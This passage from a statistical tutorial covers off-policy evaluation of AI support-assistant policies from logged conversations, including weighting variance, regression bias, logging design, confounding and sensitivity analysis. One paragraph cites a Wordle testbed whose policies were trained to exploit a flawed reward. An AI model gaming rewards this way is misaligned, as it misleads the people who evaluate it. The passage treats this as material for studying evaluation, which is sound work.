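More records help when an action is rare in the log, but the records alone may not show whether an action is rare or impossible. If none of 4,800 conversations contains the action, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,600. Stored propensities show whether the logging policy could have taken it. Without them, an analyst can train several outcome models and separate the disagreement between the models from the noise in the outcomes, as *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* does (Sun, Chan and colleagues, 2024). More data reduces the disagreement, while reducing the noise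 takes more informative features. But if the logging policy never takes an action, the disagreement about that action should persist however much data the company logs.

### The variance of the weighting estimator

Let $p$ be the probability that the logging policy takes all the actions that the new policy $d$ would take in a given conversation. With several decisions, $p$ is a product of propensities. The weight $W$ is $1/p$ if all the logged actions agree with $d$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1.

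Consider a doubly robust estimator whose outcome model captures only the mean, so that it predicts the same outcome $V = V(d)$ for every conversation. Each conversation contributes $V + W(Y-V)$. The mean of this contribution is $V$. A conversation agrees with $d$ with probability $p$, and its squared weight is then $1/p^2$, so the variance is

$$\mathbb E\left[W^2 (Y-V)^2\right] = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\{Y^*(d)-V\}^2}{p}\right].$$

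If $p$ is the same for all conversations, this equals $\sigma^2/p$. The required sample size is proportional to the variance, so it grows by a factor of $1/p$. This is because only a share $p$ of the conversations agree with the new policy, and the company needs as many of those as it would need if the new policy had run live. In practice $V$ is unknown, but dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the weights gives an estimate with the same variance in large samples.

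If the logging policy chose between handing over and answering with equal probability at both decisions, $p$ is 1/4 and the factor is 4, so the 4,800 conversations become about 19,200. This is slightly too high if the new policy hands some conversations over at the first message, because those involve only one decision and have a factor of 2. Plain weighting without an outcome model needs much more data, with a factor of 14 for a policy with a value of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

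The factor grows quickly when the log contains few of the new policy's actions. Suppose the assistant also decides at each message whether to search the company's help pages, and that it searched 5% of the time. For a new policy that always searches at two messages, $p$ is 1/400, and the company needs 1.9 million conversations. At 400 conversations a week, collecting them takes 92 years. With ten decisions, even if the assistant chose each of two options half the time, the factor is 1,024 and the company needs 4.9 million conversations.

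Multiplying 4,800 by the factor of 4 is exact only if the company randomizes by user, so that all of a user's conversations get the same choices. The 4,800 already includes a factor of 1.4 because outcomes from the same user are correlated. If the company randomizes each conversation separately, weighting increases the variance of single outcomes but not the covariance between them. The combined factor is then $4 + 0.4 = 4.4$ instead of $4 \times 1.4 = 5.6$, and about 15,100 conversations are enough.

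When $p$ varies across conversations but the variance of outcomes is the same in all of them, the factor is the average of $1/p$, so a few conversations with very small $p$ can dominate it. If the logging policy had a 1 in 1,000 probability of choosing the new policy's action in 1% of conversations, those conversations add 10 to the factor.

### Better outcome models and long conversations

A better outcome model reduces the factor, but only up to a point. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the doubly robust estimator to several decisions and derived its variance. With a perfect outcome model, the factor for each part of the outcome's variance depends only on the decisions that came before that part emerged. Suppose the user's first message explains 20% of the variance, the user's reply explains another 30%, and the remaining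 50% emerges at the end. With fifty-fifty logging at both decisions, the overall factor is

$$0.2\times 1 + 0.3\times 2 + 0.5\times 4 = 2.8 .$$

If the log took each of the new policy's actions 5% of the time, the factor is still 206. Jiang and Li also prove that no unbiased estimator can have lower variance without further assumptions about how the outcomes arise. Their proof covers discrete observations and actions with a single outcome at the end, as in the support log.

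One such assumption is that a summary of the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. An estimator can then weight each reward by how much more often the new policy reaches that state and action than the logging policy does, instead of multiplying weights over the whole history (plain weighting). Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) show in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, under mild conditions, the variance of plain weighting grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The variance of state-based weighting can grow as slowly as the square of that number, but it is not always lower. In one of their examples with two decisions, it is 0.20, compared with 0.12 for plain weighting.

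Their analysis also assumes that the ratios between state frequencies are known. In a support conversation, the relevant state may include everything the user and the assistant have written. Almost every state then occurs only once, so the company has no good way to estimate the ratios.

### How regression trades variance for bias

Rose and colleagues' procedure uses a regression method called dynamic weighted ordinary least squares. This method estimates the gain from each decision using all the trajectories that reach it, including those that depart from the new policy at other decisions. It then adds up the gains and never multiplies weights across decisions.

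Suppose that the new policy's action at each of $K$ decisions adds a constant amount to the outcome, whatever happened before, and that the log took this action with probability $p_1$ each time. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of outcomes given the actions. Each estimated gain has variance $\sigma^2/\{n\,p_1(1-p_1)\}$. The estimator adds the gain to the share $1-p_1$ of trajectories that took the other action, so the estimated value has variance

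$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+K\,\frac{1-p_1}{p_1}\right).$$

The number of decisions now multiplies the variance instead of appearing as an exponent:

| Decisions | How often the log took the new policy's action | Factor with weighting | Factor with regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5% | 400 | 39 |
| 10 | 50% | 1,024 | 11 |

The saving depends entirely on the blip model being correct. Suppose a second search of the help pages is partly redundant, so that two searches together add 0.05 less to the outcome than the sum of their separate gains. A model with constant gains leaves out this redundancy. If the log searched 5% of the time at each message, the model's estimate of the value of always searching is too high by $0.95^2\times 0.05 = 0.045$, which is more than the margin of 0.04 that the company wants to detect. A larger log narrows the confidence interval but does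 not remove this error.

The analyst could add the redundancy to the blip model and estimate it. But only 1 in 400 conversations contains both searches, so the estimate of this coefficient has a variance of $443\,\sigma^2/n$. Checking the assumption therefore takes about as much data as doing without it. Poor overlap widens the confidence interval with weighting, but with regression it can leave a bias that the interval does not reflect. Jiang and Li distrust regression for evaluation because this bias is, in general, hard to quantify from data.

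### Effective sample size

Analysts often summarize overlap by the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of records $n$. If a quarter of the records have weight 4 and the rest have weight 0, it is $n/4$, or 4,800 for the 19,200 conversations.

In *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Dutta, Liu and Tang argue that analysts read too much into the effective sample size. It approximates the precision of estimates that use normalized weights, but even for those it ignores how much the outcomes vary. For example, suppose that the log always took the new policy's action in half of the conversations and 5% of the time in the other half, with the same mean outcome in both. The effective sample size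 is about a tenth of $n$. But if outcomes vary only in the badly covered half, the evaluation needs 20 times as many records for the same precision as it would if they varied only in the well covered half.

The number is even less informative about estimators that do not use weights, such as regression. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend comparing estimators by the width of their confidence intervals and using simulations to check how often those intervals contain the true value.

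The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high because the log happens to lack the records with the largest weights. Suppose the propensity of the new policy's action is 1/2 in 90% of conversations and 1/1,000 in the rest. In a log of 500 conversations, there is a 95% chance that none of the rarely logged actions appears. Every nonzero weight is then 2, and the effective sample size is about 225. Calculated from the true average of the squared weights, it would be about 5. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average about 0.9 instead of 1, a shortfall of roughly two standard errors.

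### Why even weights failed in *Causal Judge Evaluation*

Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, in which weighting was no better than guessing, tests these ideas on language models. Their logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. They compared it with a copy that used a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. All five policies answered all 4,961 prompts. They tested 13 estimators on samples of 500 to about 5,000 prompts and repeated each setting 50 times.

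They also tried to rescue weighting by stabilizing the weights. Their method replaces the raw weights with a blend of smoother ones that rise or fall steadily with a cheap AI judge's score. This made the weights much more even:

| New policy | ESS with raw weights | ESS after stabilizing | Share of log typical of the new policy | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.9× |
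| Different prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 60.5× |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 23.8× |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 37.6× |

The effective sample size rose above 80% for every policy and above 90% for two of them, but the estimates still ranked pairs of policies no better than chance. Similar weights prevent a few records from dominating the average, but they add no information about answers that are missing from the log.

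Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error. Let $T$ be the set of answers typical of the new policy, defined so that a share $\alpha = 0.9$ of its answers belong to $T$, and let $\beta$ be the share of logged answers in $T$. The log has about $\beta n$ records in $T$, and their weights average $\alpha/\beta$. If outcomes in $T$ have a standard deviation of at least $\sigma_T$, then

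$$\text{standard error} \ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_T\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the true weights vary within $T$. Stabilizing the weights does not change any of these quantities.

They attribute the failure mainly to low $\beta$, meaning that the logging model rarely produced answers typical of the other policies. Their numbers do not support this well. The term $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$ is only 2.1 for the larger model and 1.3 for the different prompt, far below the increases of 23.8 and 60.5. The policy with the different prompt also has the best coverage of the three altered policies but the largest increase. Most of the penalty must therefore come from uneven weights within $T$.

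Some of that unevenness is probably error in the computed probabilities, as the copy's low effective sample size suggests, so the experiment does not show how much of the failure comes from poor overlap and how much from that error. This also makes it hard to know how far to trust their rule of thumb, that logged answers should be relied on only if at least 70% of them are typical of the new policy. They set that threshold for detecting differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 records.

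A smaller experiment avoids the problem of unreliable propensities. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small language model plays a word-guessing game with only 156 possible guesses, so the probability of every guess is known exactly. For a policy close to the logging policy, weighting estimated a value of 0.397, and live games gave values between 0.385 and 0.401. The effective sample size rounded to 0% of the log for policies trained to exploit a flawed reward, and was 3% for the best policy that had genuinely improved. The experiment used a single random seed, but it shows that weighting can fail even with exact propensities, including when a policy differs from the logging policy because it has improved.

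### Designing the log

A company that knows it will evaluate new policies can choose its logging policy accordingly. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* simulates a recommender with 10,000 possible recommendations. The new policy chooses at random among the 10 with the highest chance of success. One logging policy chooses at random among all 10,000, and another chooses among the 10 that noisy estimates rank highest. The evaluation is about as accurate with 1,000 records from the second logging policy as with 100,000 from the first.

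Under uniform logging, only one record in a thousand contains a recommendation that the new policy might make, and its weight is 1,000. A log of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no such record, which makes the estimate zero. If exactly one appears and the user likes the recommendation, the estimate is one. With the personalized log, if the noisy estimates leave out some of the new policy's 10 recommendations, the resulting bias remains at any sample size.

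For a known new policy, the best logging probabilities follow from the variance. Take one context, and let the new policy choose action $a$ with probability $t(a)$ and the logging policy choose it with probability $\ell(a)$. Outcomes are 0 or 1, with success probability $\mu(a)$. The only part of the variance that depends on $\ell$ is $\sum_a t(a)^2\mu(a)/\ell(a)$. Because the logging probabilities sum to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

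$$\left(\sum_a t(a)\sqrt{\mu(a)}\right)^2 = \left(\sum_a \frac{t(a)\sqrt{\mu(a)}}{\sqrt{\ell(a)}}\,\sqrt{\ell(a)}\right)^2 \le\ \sum_a \frac{t(a)^2\mu(a)}{\ell(a)} .$$

The two sides are equal when $\ell(a)$ is proportional to $t(a)\sqrt{\mu(a)}$, so this allocation minimizes the variance. It gives a larger share of the log to actions that the new policy takes often and that often succeed, because in plain weighting the large contributions come from successes. With an outcome model, the standard deviation of the prediction errors replaces $\sqrt{\mu(a)}$.

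Suppose the new policy takes one action 10% of the time, with a success rate of 90%, and a second action the other 90% of the time, with a success rate of 10%. In the best log, the first action appears 25% of the time. An evaluation based on that log needs 24% fewer records than one that runs the new policy, and more users get a successful outcome during data collection. If the new policy always takes the same action in a given context, however, the best log comes from running the new policy, and off-policy evaluation has no advantage over a live test.

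A company that wants to learn a policy doesn't yet know what that policy will be. If nothing is known about either the new policy or the outcomes, uniform randomization minimizes the worst-case error. With several candidate policies, the average of $t(a)^2$ over the candidates replaces $t(a)^2$. For example, if nine out of ten candidates would hand over a certain kind of conversation, one would answer it, and outcomes are similar, the logging probabilities should be proportional to $\sqrt{0.9}$ and $\sqrt{0.1}$, which gives 75% for handing over and 25% for answering.

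The same calculation applies if the company expects the new policy to depart from the present one in about 10% of conversations but does not know which ones. Suppose the log takes the present policy's action most of the time and explores the alternative at a fixed rate. For one decision and independent outcomes, the 857 conversations of the textbook formula become:

| Exploration rate | Factor | Conversations |
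|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9 | 9,350 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 2,530 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1,710 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 1,370 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1,710 |

Raising the exploration rate from 1% to 5% reduces the number of records needed far more than raising it from 5% to 25%. Since exploration may give users worse service, a rate of 5% or 10% is probably a reasonable compromise here.

### Sample size formulas that include overlap

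Medical statisticians have recently published sample size formulas that take overlap as an input, for use in observational studies. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference in observational studies* (Liu, Yang and Li, 2025) covers weighting estimates of the average effect of treating everyone compared with treating no one. Besides the usual inputs, the planner supplies a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how similar the propensities are in the treated and untreated groups, and another for how strongly the outcome is related to the propensity. A first coefficient of 1 means perfect overlap, as in a randomized trial.

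They tested the formula on simulated patients, with half of them treated and a target power of 80%:

| Overlap coefficient | Size from the trial formula | Its actual power | Size from the new formula | Size with overlap weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 629 | 80% | 645 | 630 |
| 0.93 | 626 | 73% | 754 | 711 |
| 0.88 | 624 | 60% | 993 | 796 |
| 0.84 | 623 | 48% | 1,290 | 877 |
| 0.81 | 622 | 40% | 1,617 | 918 |

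Studies sized by the new formula had 78% to 83% power when the analysis used the true propensities and 85% to 88% when it used estimated ones. Estimating the propensities corrects for chance imbalances in the sample, so it can help even when the true values are known.

The last column uses overlap weights, as dynamic weighted least squares does. These weights require far fewer records because the resulting estimate covers only the effect among patients for whom either choice was plausible. A company that releases a policy for all its users, however, needs the policy's value over all of them.

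A single overlap coefficient does not determine how many propensities lie very close to 0 or 1, and the variance depends heavily on those. If the propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the overlap coefficient is 0.79, but the variance of the weighting estimator is infinite because the average of $1/p$ is infinite. For the same coefficient, the formula gives a sample size only about three times that of a randomized trial, because it is based on a distribution with fewer extreme propensities.

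*Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) quantifies this limit for outcomes such as the time until a relapse. It measures overlap by the area that the two groups' propensity distributions share. Under the paper's assumed distribution, when half the patients get the treatment, the weighted estimate has a finite variance only if this area is above 0.50. The threshold rises toward 0.63 as the groups become more unequal in size.

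Planners with pilot data can estimate the variance directly. Hong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Estimator-Aligned Prospective Sample Size Determination*, run the planned weighted analysis on bootstrap samples of the pilot and base the sample size on a chosen quantile of the resulting variances. In a simulated drug safety study with a rare outcome and pilots of 600 patients, the trial formula gave a sample size of 1,940 patients, which had 77% power rather than the target 80%. Using the median variance gave 2,300 patients on average, but only 44% of pilots led to a large enough study. Using the 90th percentile raised the average to 3,371 patients and the share of pilots that led to a large enough study to 90%. In a simulation of health care costs, the trial formula gave a larger sample size than needed, probably because weighting by estimated propensities also removed some of the variation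 due to patient characteristics.

A small pilot may contain almost no records that agree with the new policy. If the logging policy took each of two required actions 5% of the time, a pilot of 400 conversations contains on average one that follows the new policy throughout, and 37% of such pilots contain none. For a single decision, the planner can avoid this problem by looking up the stored propensity $p$ of the action that the new policy would choose in each pilot context, then averaging $1/p$ over all contexts. This estimates the factor from all 400 records, whichever actions were logged.

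## Confounding: when the log omits what drove the choices

Even with good overlap, estimates from a log can be biased if whoever chose the actions used information that the log lacks. Suppose human agents watch the support assistant and take over conversations they expect to go badly. They judge by the user's tone or the state of the account, but the log records only that they took over. Of 1,000 conversations, half are easy and half are hard. The outcome is 1 if anyone solves the problem and 0 otherwise.

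| Conversations | Assistant kept | Solved | Human took over | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Hard | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| All | 500 | 390 (78%) | 500 | 295 (59%) |

Handing a conversation to a human raises the success rate by 5 points in easy conversations and by 20 points in hard ones. But the log doesn't record which conversations were hard, so an analyst sees only the last row, where handovers appear to lower the rate by 19 points. A policy learned from this log would stop all handovers. The success rate would then fall from 68.5% to 60%, although the analyst would expect it to rise to 78%.

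Changing the estimator does not help. Outcome regression, inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator all give the assistant a 78% success rate. The weighting estimate, for example, uses the observed propensity of 1/2 and is 390/(0.5 × 1,000) = 78%. In Prado and colleagues' debt-collection simulator, several simple estimators agreed closely, but all of them underestimated the value of a policy of field visits by about a fifth. The agreement followed from algebra, so it was no evidence that the estimates were right. More flexible models disagreed with one another but also underestimated the policy's value.

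### More records make a false pass more likely

Let $b$ be the bias, the amount by which the estimate would still be too high with unlimited data. If a policy is no better than the baseline, the test statistic has mean $\sqrt n\,b/\sigma$ instead of zero, so

$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,b}{\sigma}-z_{1-\alpha}\right).$$

A study with a 5% level and 90% power at the margin $\eta$ has $\sqrt n\,\eta/\sigma = 2.93$. If the bias is $\eta/2$, the statistic has mean 1.46, and the useless policy passes with probability $\Phi(1.46-1.645)=0.43$, as in the example of the biased AI judge. As $n$ grows, the standard error $\sigma/\sqrt n$ shrinks but $b$ stays the same, so the probability approaches 1. For the support assistant, with a margin of 0.04, a policy no better than the baseline passes this often:

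| Bias | 857 conversations | 3,430 | 13,700 | 85,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.004 | 9% | 14% | 32% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 18% | 43% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 43% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Rosenbaum (2012), in *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study*, argues for this reason that large observational studies are in one sense more vulnerable to hidden bias than small ones. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, recall a well-known example from medicine. A 1990 review concluded that observational data strongly supported a protective effect of dietary carotenoids against lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomized trial of beta carotene found 18% more lung cancer among the men who took it. People who take vitamins tend to be healthier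 and richer to begin with, and the earlier studies probably hadn't fully adjusted for this.

A pilot does not reveal confounding, because it comes from the same population and has the same bias. The procedure of Rose and colleagues assumes sequential ignorability. Applied to a pilot from the handover log, it would most likely show a large advantage for ending handovers and compute a finite sample size. The full study would then confirm the pilot's result. A bias in the policy's favor even makes an infinite sample size less likely, because fewer pilot estimates fall below the baseline. Holding out part of the log for the final test does not help, because the held-out records are confounded too.

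### Which AI logs are free of confounding

A log is free of confounding if software chose the actions and the log contains every input that the software used. A rule with no randomness satisfies this condition, but then overlap fails. The safest log comes from a system that randomizes its choices and records all inputs and the probability of each choice.

Stored probabilities can compensate for a missing input. Suppose software had made the handovers at random, with probability 20% in easy conversations and 80% in hard ones, and had stored the probability each time. The assistant would then have kept easy conversations with probability 0.8 and hard ones with probability 0.2. Weighting by the inverse of these probabilities gives $(360/0.8+30/0.2)/1{,}000 = 60\%$, the correct value, even though the log doesn't record which conversations were hard. Plain outcome regression on the recorded context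 would still give 78%.

Confounding is likely when people make the choices. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of readers who like concise prose, choose a model known for it and rate it highly. In coding, a project's difficulty may affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether its patch works. Requests for another answer cause a similar problem, because users make them mostly when the first answer has failed. A model that writes the second answers therefore gets harder requests and looks worse than it is.

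An automatic router can also produce a confounded log if the company does not store everything the router used, such as the user's earlier conversations. Frauen and colleagues point out that when a router sends harder queries to a larger model, the larger model can look worse. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, learn routers from logs that contain only the chosen model's outcome. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to adjust for the old router's choices.

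Sometimes the log contains variables that the new policy will not have. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) studies this situation in synthetic data and an Alzheimer's disease simulator. It compares a method that uses these variables for learning and evaluation with a naive doubly robust method that discards them. Discarding them reintroduces confounding, so an analyst should adjust for them even though the new policy cannot use them.

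Randomizing the actions does not prevent bias from selective feedback. Suppose the assistant solves 60% of problems, and a rating is left by 30% of users whose problem was solved and 20% of users whose problem was not. The success rate among rated conversations is then 69%. Suppose a new policy also solves 60% of problems but asks for a rating whenever a user says thank you, so that 40% of users with a solved problem leave one. The success rate among rated conversations rises to 75%, an apparent gain of 6 points, which is larger than the margin the company wants to detect.

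### Bounding the effect of a hidden factor

A *sensitivity analysis* asks how far an estimate could be off if the hidden confounding has a limited strength. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the log takes the new policy's action given the recorded context $x$, and $e(x,u)$ the same probability given a hidden factor $u$ as well. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhao and colleagues use, limits how much the hidden factor can change the odds:

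$$\frac1\Gamma \le \frac{e(x,u)/\{1-e(x,u)\}}{e(x)/\{1-e(x)\}} \le \Gamma .$$

(They write $\Lambda$ for $\Gamma$.) At $\Gamma=1$, there is no hidden confounding. At $\Gamma=2$, the hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds of the action.

In the handover example, let $q=0.78$ be the assistant's success rate in the conversations it kept, and $q'$ the rate it would have had in those that humans took over. By Bayes' rule, failures can be at most $\Gamma$ times as common in the second group as in the first, and successes must be at least $1/\Gamma$ times as common. Each group contains half of the conversations, so the value of never handing over satisfies

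$$V \ \ge\ \tfrac12\,q+\tfrac12\max\{\,1-\Gamma(1-q),\ q/\Gamma\,\}.$$

| $\Gamma$ | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.64 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the share solved | 78.0% | 75.3% | 72.5% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% |

The present share is 68.5%, so the bound still shows an improvement only if $\Gamma$ is below 1.86. In this example the assistant kept easy conversations at odds of 4 to 1 and hard ones at odds of 1 to 4. The overall odds were even, so difficulty corresponds to $\Gamma=4$. At that value, the bound is well below the true 60% because it allows for a hidden factor that predicts failure better than difficulty does.

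With a finite sample, the bound itself is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues recompute it on many bootstrap samples and use a low percentile as the confidence limit. Their calculation ignores one constraint on the true propensities, so it gives a looser bound, 64% instead of 67% at $\Gamma=2$. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) develops an estimator for the tightest bounds the model allows.

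The same model covers selective feedback if $e$ is the probability that a user leaves a rating. In the thank-you message example, 32% of users respond and 75% of the rated conversations are successes. The lower bound on the true success rate is 66.5% at $\Gamma=1.5$ and falls to the actual 60% at $\Gamma=1.88$.

Without any limit on $\Gamma$, the log shows only that never handing over would solve between 39% and 89% of problems. Taufiq derives bounds that hold for several decisions under arbitrary confounding, and uses them to find errors in simulators of real systems. Wide bounds are more useful for finding these errors than for certification, because a prediction outside even a wide range must be wrong.

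The data do not reveal $\Gamma$, so someone has to choose it. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) calibrates it in a study of job training, where eligibility was randomized but participation was not. The paper uses the eligibility lottery to get separate bounds on the effect, then picks the smallest $\Gamma$ at which the sensitivity analysis is at least as cautious as those bounds. A company could do the same with a small experiment. If the experiment showed that the assistant alone solves 60% of problems, $\Gamma$ would have to be at least 2.64.

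A hidden factor can cause larger errors when a policy makes several decisions. If it can change the odds by a factor of 1.1 at each of ten decisions, the weight on a whole trajectory can be wrong by a factor of up to $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$.

### Design sensitivity

A company that wants its result to hold up under some hidden confounding can plan for that in advance. Let $b_\Gamma$ be the largest bias that $\Gamma$ permits, and $\sigma_\Gamma/\sqrt n$ the standard error of the estimated lower bound. The company certifies the policy only if this lower bound is significantly above the baseline. By the same steps as in the textbook formula, it needs

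$$n=\left(\frac{\sigma_\Gamma\,(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\phi})}{\eta-b_\Gamma}\right)^2 .$$

As $b_\Gamma$ approaches $\eta$, the required sample size goes to infinity. Rosenbaum (2004), in *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, calls the value of $\Gamma$ at which $b_\Gamma = \eta$ the *design sensitivity*. As the sample grows, the power of the sensitivity analysis approaches 1 for $\Gamma$ below this value and 0 for $\Gamma$ above it.

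Suppose a new policy solves 74% of problems, the baseline is 70%, and the log took the policy's action half of the time. At small values of $\Gamma$, the bound from the handover example gives $b_\Gamma = 0.13\,(\Gamma-1)$. For 90% power, the company needs this many independent conversations:

| $\Gamma$ the result must withstand | Advantage left to detect | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.040 | 2,060 |
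| 1.05 | 0.034 | 3,090 |
| 1.10 | 0.027 | 4,980 |
| 1.20 | 0.014 | 20,300 |
| 1.25 | 0.008 | 74,100 |
| 1.30 | 0.001 | 4.4 million |
| above 1.31 | none | no number is enough |

These figures are for a log that has no confounding, although the company cannot be sure of that. Planners assume no confounding because a high chance of passing is desirable only if the improvement is real. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) explains that with a large bias and a small effect, a study would reject the hypothesis of no effect even if that hypothesis were true.

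A larger true advantage raises the design sensitivity, which would be 2 instead of 1.31 if the policy solved 80% of problems. Rosenbaum cites an early study of heavy smoking and lung cancer whose conclusion holds for hidden bias up to about $\Gamma=6$, and a study linking coffee to heart attacks whose conclusion holds only up to about 1.3. His $\Gamma$ compares two people with the same recorded history rather than one person with the average, so the numbers are not exactly comparable. According to his 2012 paper, a value of 1.25 in matched pairs corresponds to a hidden factor that doubles both the odds of treatment and the odds of a better outcome, so an advantage of 4 points is fragile by that measure.

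A planner can also raise the design sensitivity by changing the study design or the analysis. *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* (2019) notes that comparing more similar people makes a conclusion more precise and more robust to hidden bias. In one of Rosenbaum's simulations with 500 matched pairs, switching from a standard rank test to a test that adapts to the data raised the power of a sensitivity analysis from 2% to 87%.

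Huang, Soriano and Pimentel (2023), in *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies*, extend the idea to weighted estimates. They give a power formula that planners can solve for $n$, and suggest using a planning sample to estimate how the outcomes vary. A pilot could serve as that sample. In their reanalysis of support for Colombia's 2016 peace deal, dropping 3 municipalities with extreme weights, out of 1,123, made the design much more robust. An outcome model that explained half of the variation helped little under one of their two sensitivity models. As with the refund conversations, a company that drops contexts from its evaluation should keep its present policy in those contexts.

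### A sensitivity check that missed the problem

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to learn a policy for prescribing blood-thinning drugs, and evaluated it with fitted Q-evaluation, a regression method. One version of the outcome combined a patient's disability after three months with a penalty for early deterioration. By this measure, the learned policy beat the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then used a model to predict both parts of the outcome from the patient's condition on admission, and subtracted the predictions. The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

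With disability after one year as the outcome, subtracting the prediction reduced the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004. This is the more informative comparison because nothing else about the outcome changed. Both policies treat the same patients, so in an exact evaluation, subtracting a prediction based on their condition on admission would lower both values equally and leave the gain unchanged. The gain's disappearance suggests that the regression had not fully adjusted for severity, even though severity was in the records.

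Rhee also computed an *E-value*, which measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The E-value for the three-month result was 18.37, which looks very safe, but Rhee points out that this check covers only factors missing from the records. Another weakness is that his calculation divides the gain by its standard error, so a larger dataset would give a higher E-value even if the confounding were just as strong.

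### Proxies and instruments

Some methods use a *proxy*, a recorded variable that reflects the hidden factor, to try to remove the bias instead of bounding it. Suppose a classifier uses the user's messages to flag 80% of the hard conversations and 20% of the easy ones. Among the conversations the assistant kept, it solved 60% of the flagged ones and 86% of the others. Flagged and unflagged conversations each make up half of the total, so adjusting for the flag gives an estimate of 73% for never handing over. This is still far above the true 60%, because the classifier mislabels 20% of conversations.

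With several proxies whose errors are unrelated, an analyst can in principle estimate how noisy each one is and correct for the remaining bias. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work that obtains valid intervals for a policy's value this way, under structural assumptions about the proxies. Two classifiers that read the same messages in the support log would probably make the same mistakes, so they could not be used this way.

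An *instrument* is something that changes the action, is unrelated to the hidden factor, and affects the outcome only through the action. Rosenbaum's 2012 paper describes a study of 344 matched pairs of patients with ovarian cancer that used the type of doctor in this way. Doctors usually give more chemotherapy to sicker patients, but medical oncologists also give more than gynecological oncologists do. Over five years, the medical oncologists' patients had 16.5 weeks of chemotherapy on average, compared with 12.1 for the gynecological oncologists' patients. Median survival was about three years in both groups, and the medical oncologists' patients had more weeks of side effects. Critics replied that the two groups of patients might differ in unrecorded ways, such as how much of the tumor remained after surgery.

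For the support assistant, the number of human agents on duty could be an instrument, unless busy hours also bring harder problems. Estimating the effect of a handover this way takes about 100 times as many records as an experiment that sets the action directly, if extra staff raises the share of handovers by 10 percentage points. The estimate applies only to conversations whose handling depends on staffing. For policies with several decisions, the methods that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reviews require an instrument at every step.

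### A small randomized slice

The company can also replace the human agents' choices with random ones in a small share of conversations and flag those conversations in the log. Prado and colleagues tested this with logs of a million loans in which 8% of eligible decisions were random. Estimates from the flagged decisions did not have the large error from hidden factors, but their intervals were about three times as wide as those from the whole log. Matching the whole log's interval width would take about nine times as many records, and the wider intervals often left it unclear which policy was better.

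Checking the full log against the randomized slice, and trusting the log if the two estimates agree, takes more randomized data than certifying the policy from the slice alone. In the example with a 4-point advantage, 2,060 randomized conversations are enough to certify the policy directly, but detecting a 2-point bias in the log with the same power takes 8,240. With a smaller slice, agreement between the two estimates does not rule out a bias large enough to cause false passes.

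The log is more useful for training an outcome model, which a doubly robust estimator then corrects using the known probabilities in the slice. If the model explains half the variation in outcomes, the slice needs about 1,030 conversations. At 8% of traffic, collecting them takes about 12,900 conversations in total, or 32 weeks at 400 a week. The slice gives a valid result whatever the human agents saw, whereas the sensitivity analysis needed 20,300 conversations to withstand $\Gamma=1.2$.

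Jin and Syrgkanis measured how much a confounded log adds to a small experiment. They used summaries of 48 news articles by 20 language models and simulated users who chose models according to their tastes. The table shows how much score each approach lost, on a scale from 0 to 1, by not recommending the best model for each article:

| Randomized outcomes | Logged outcomes | Experiment alone | Best method using the log |
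|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

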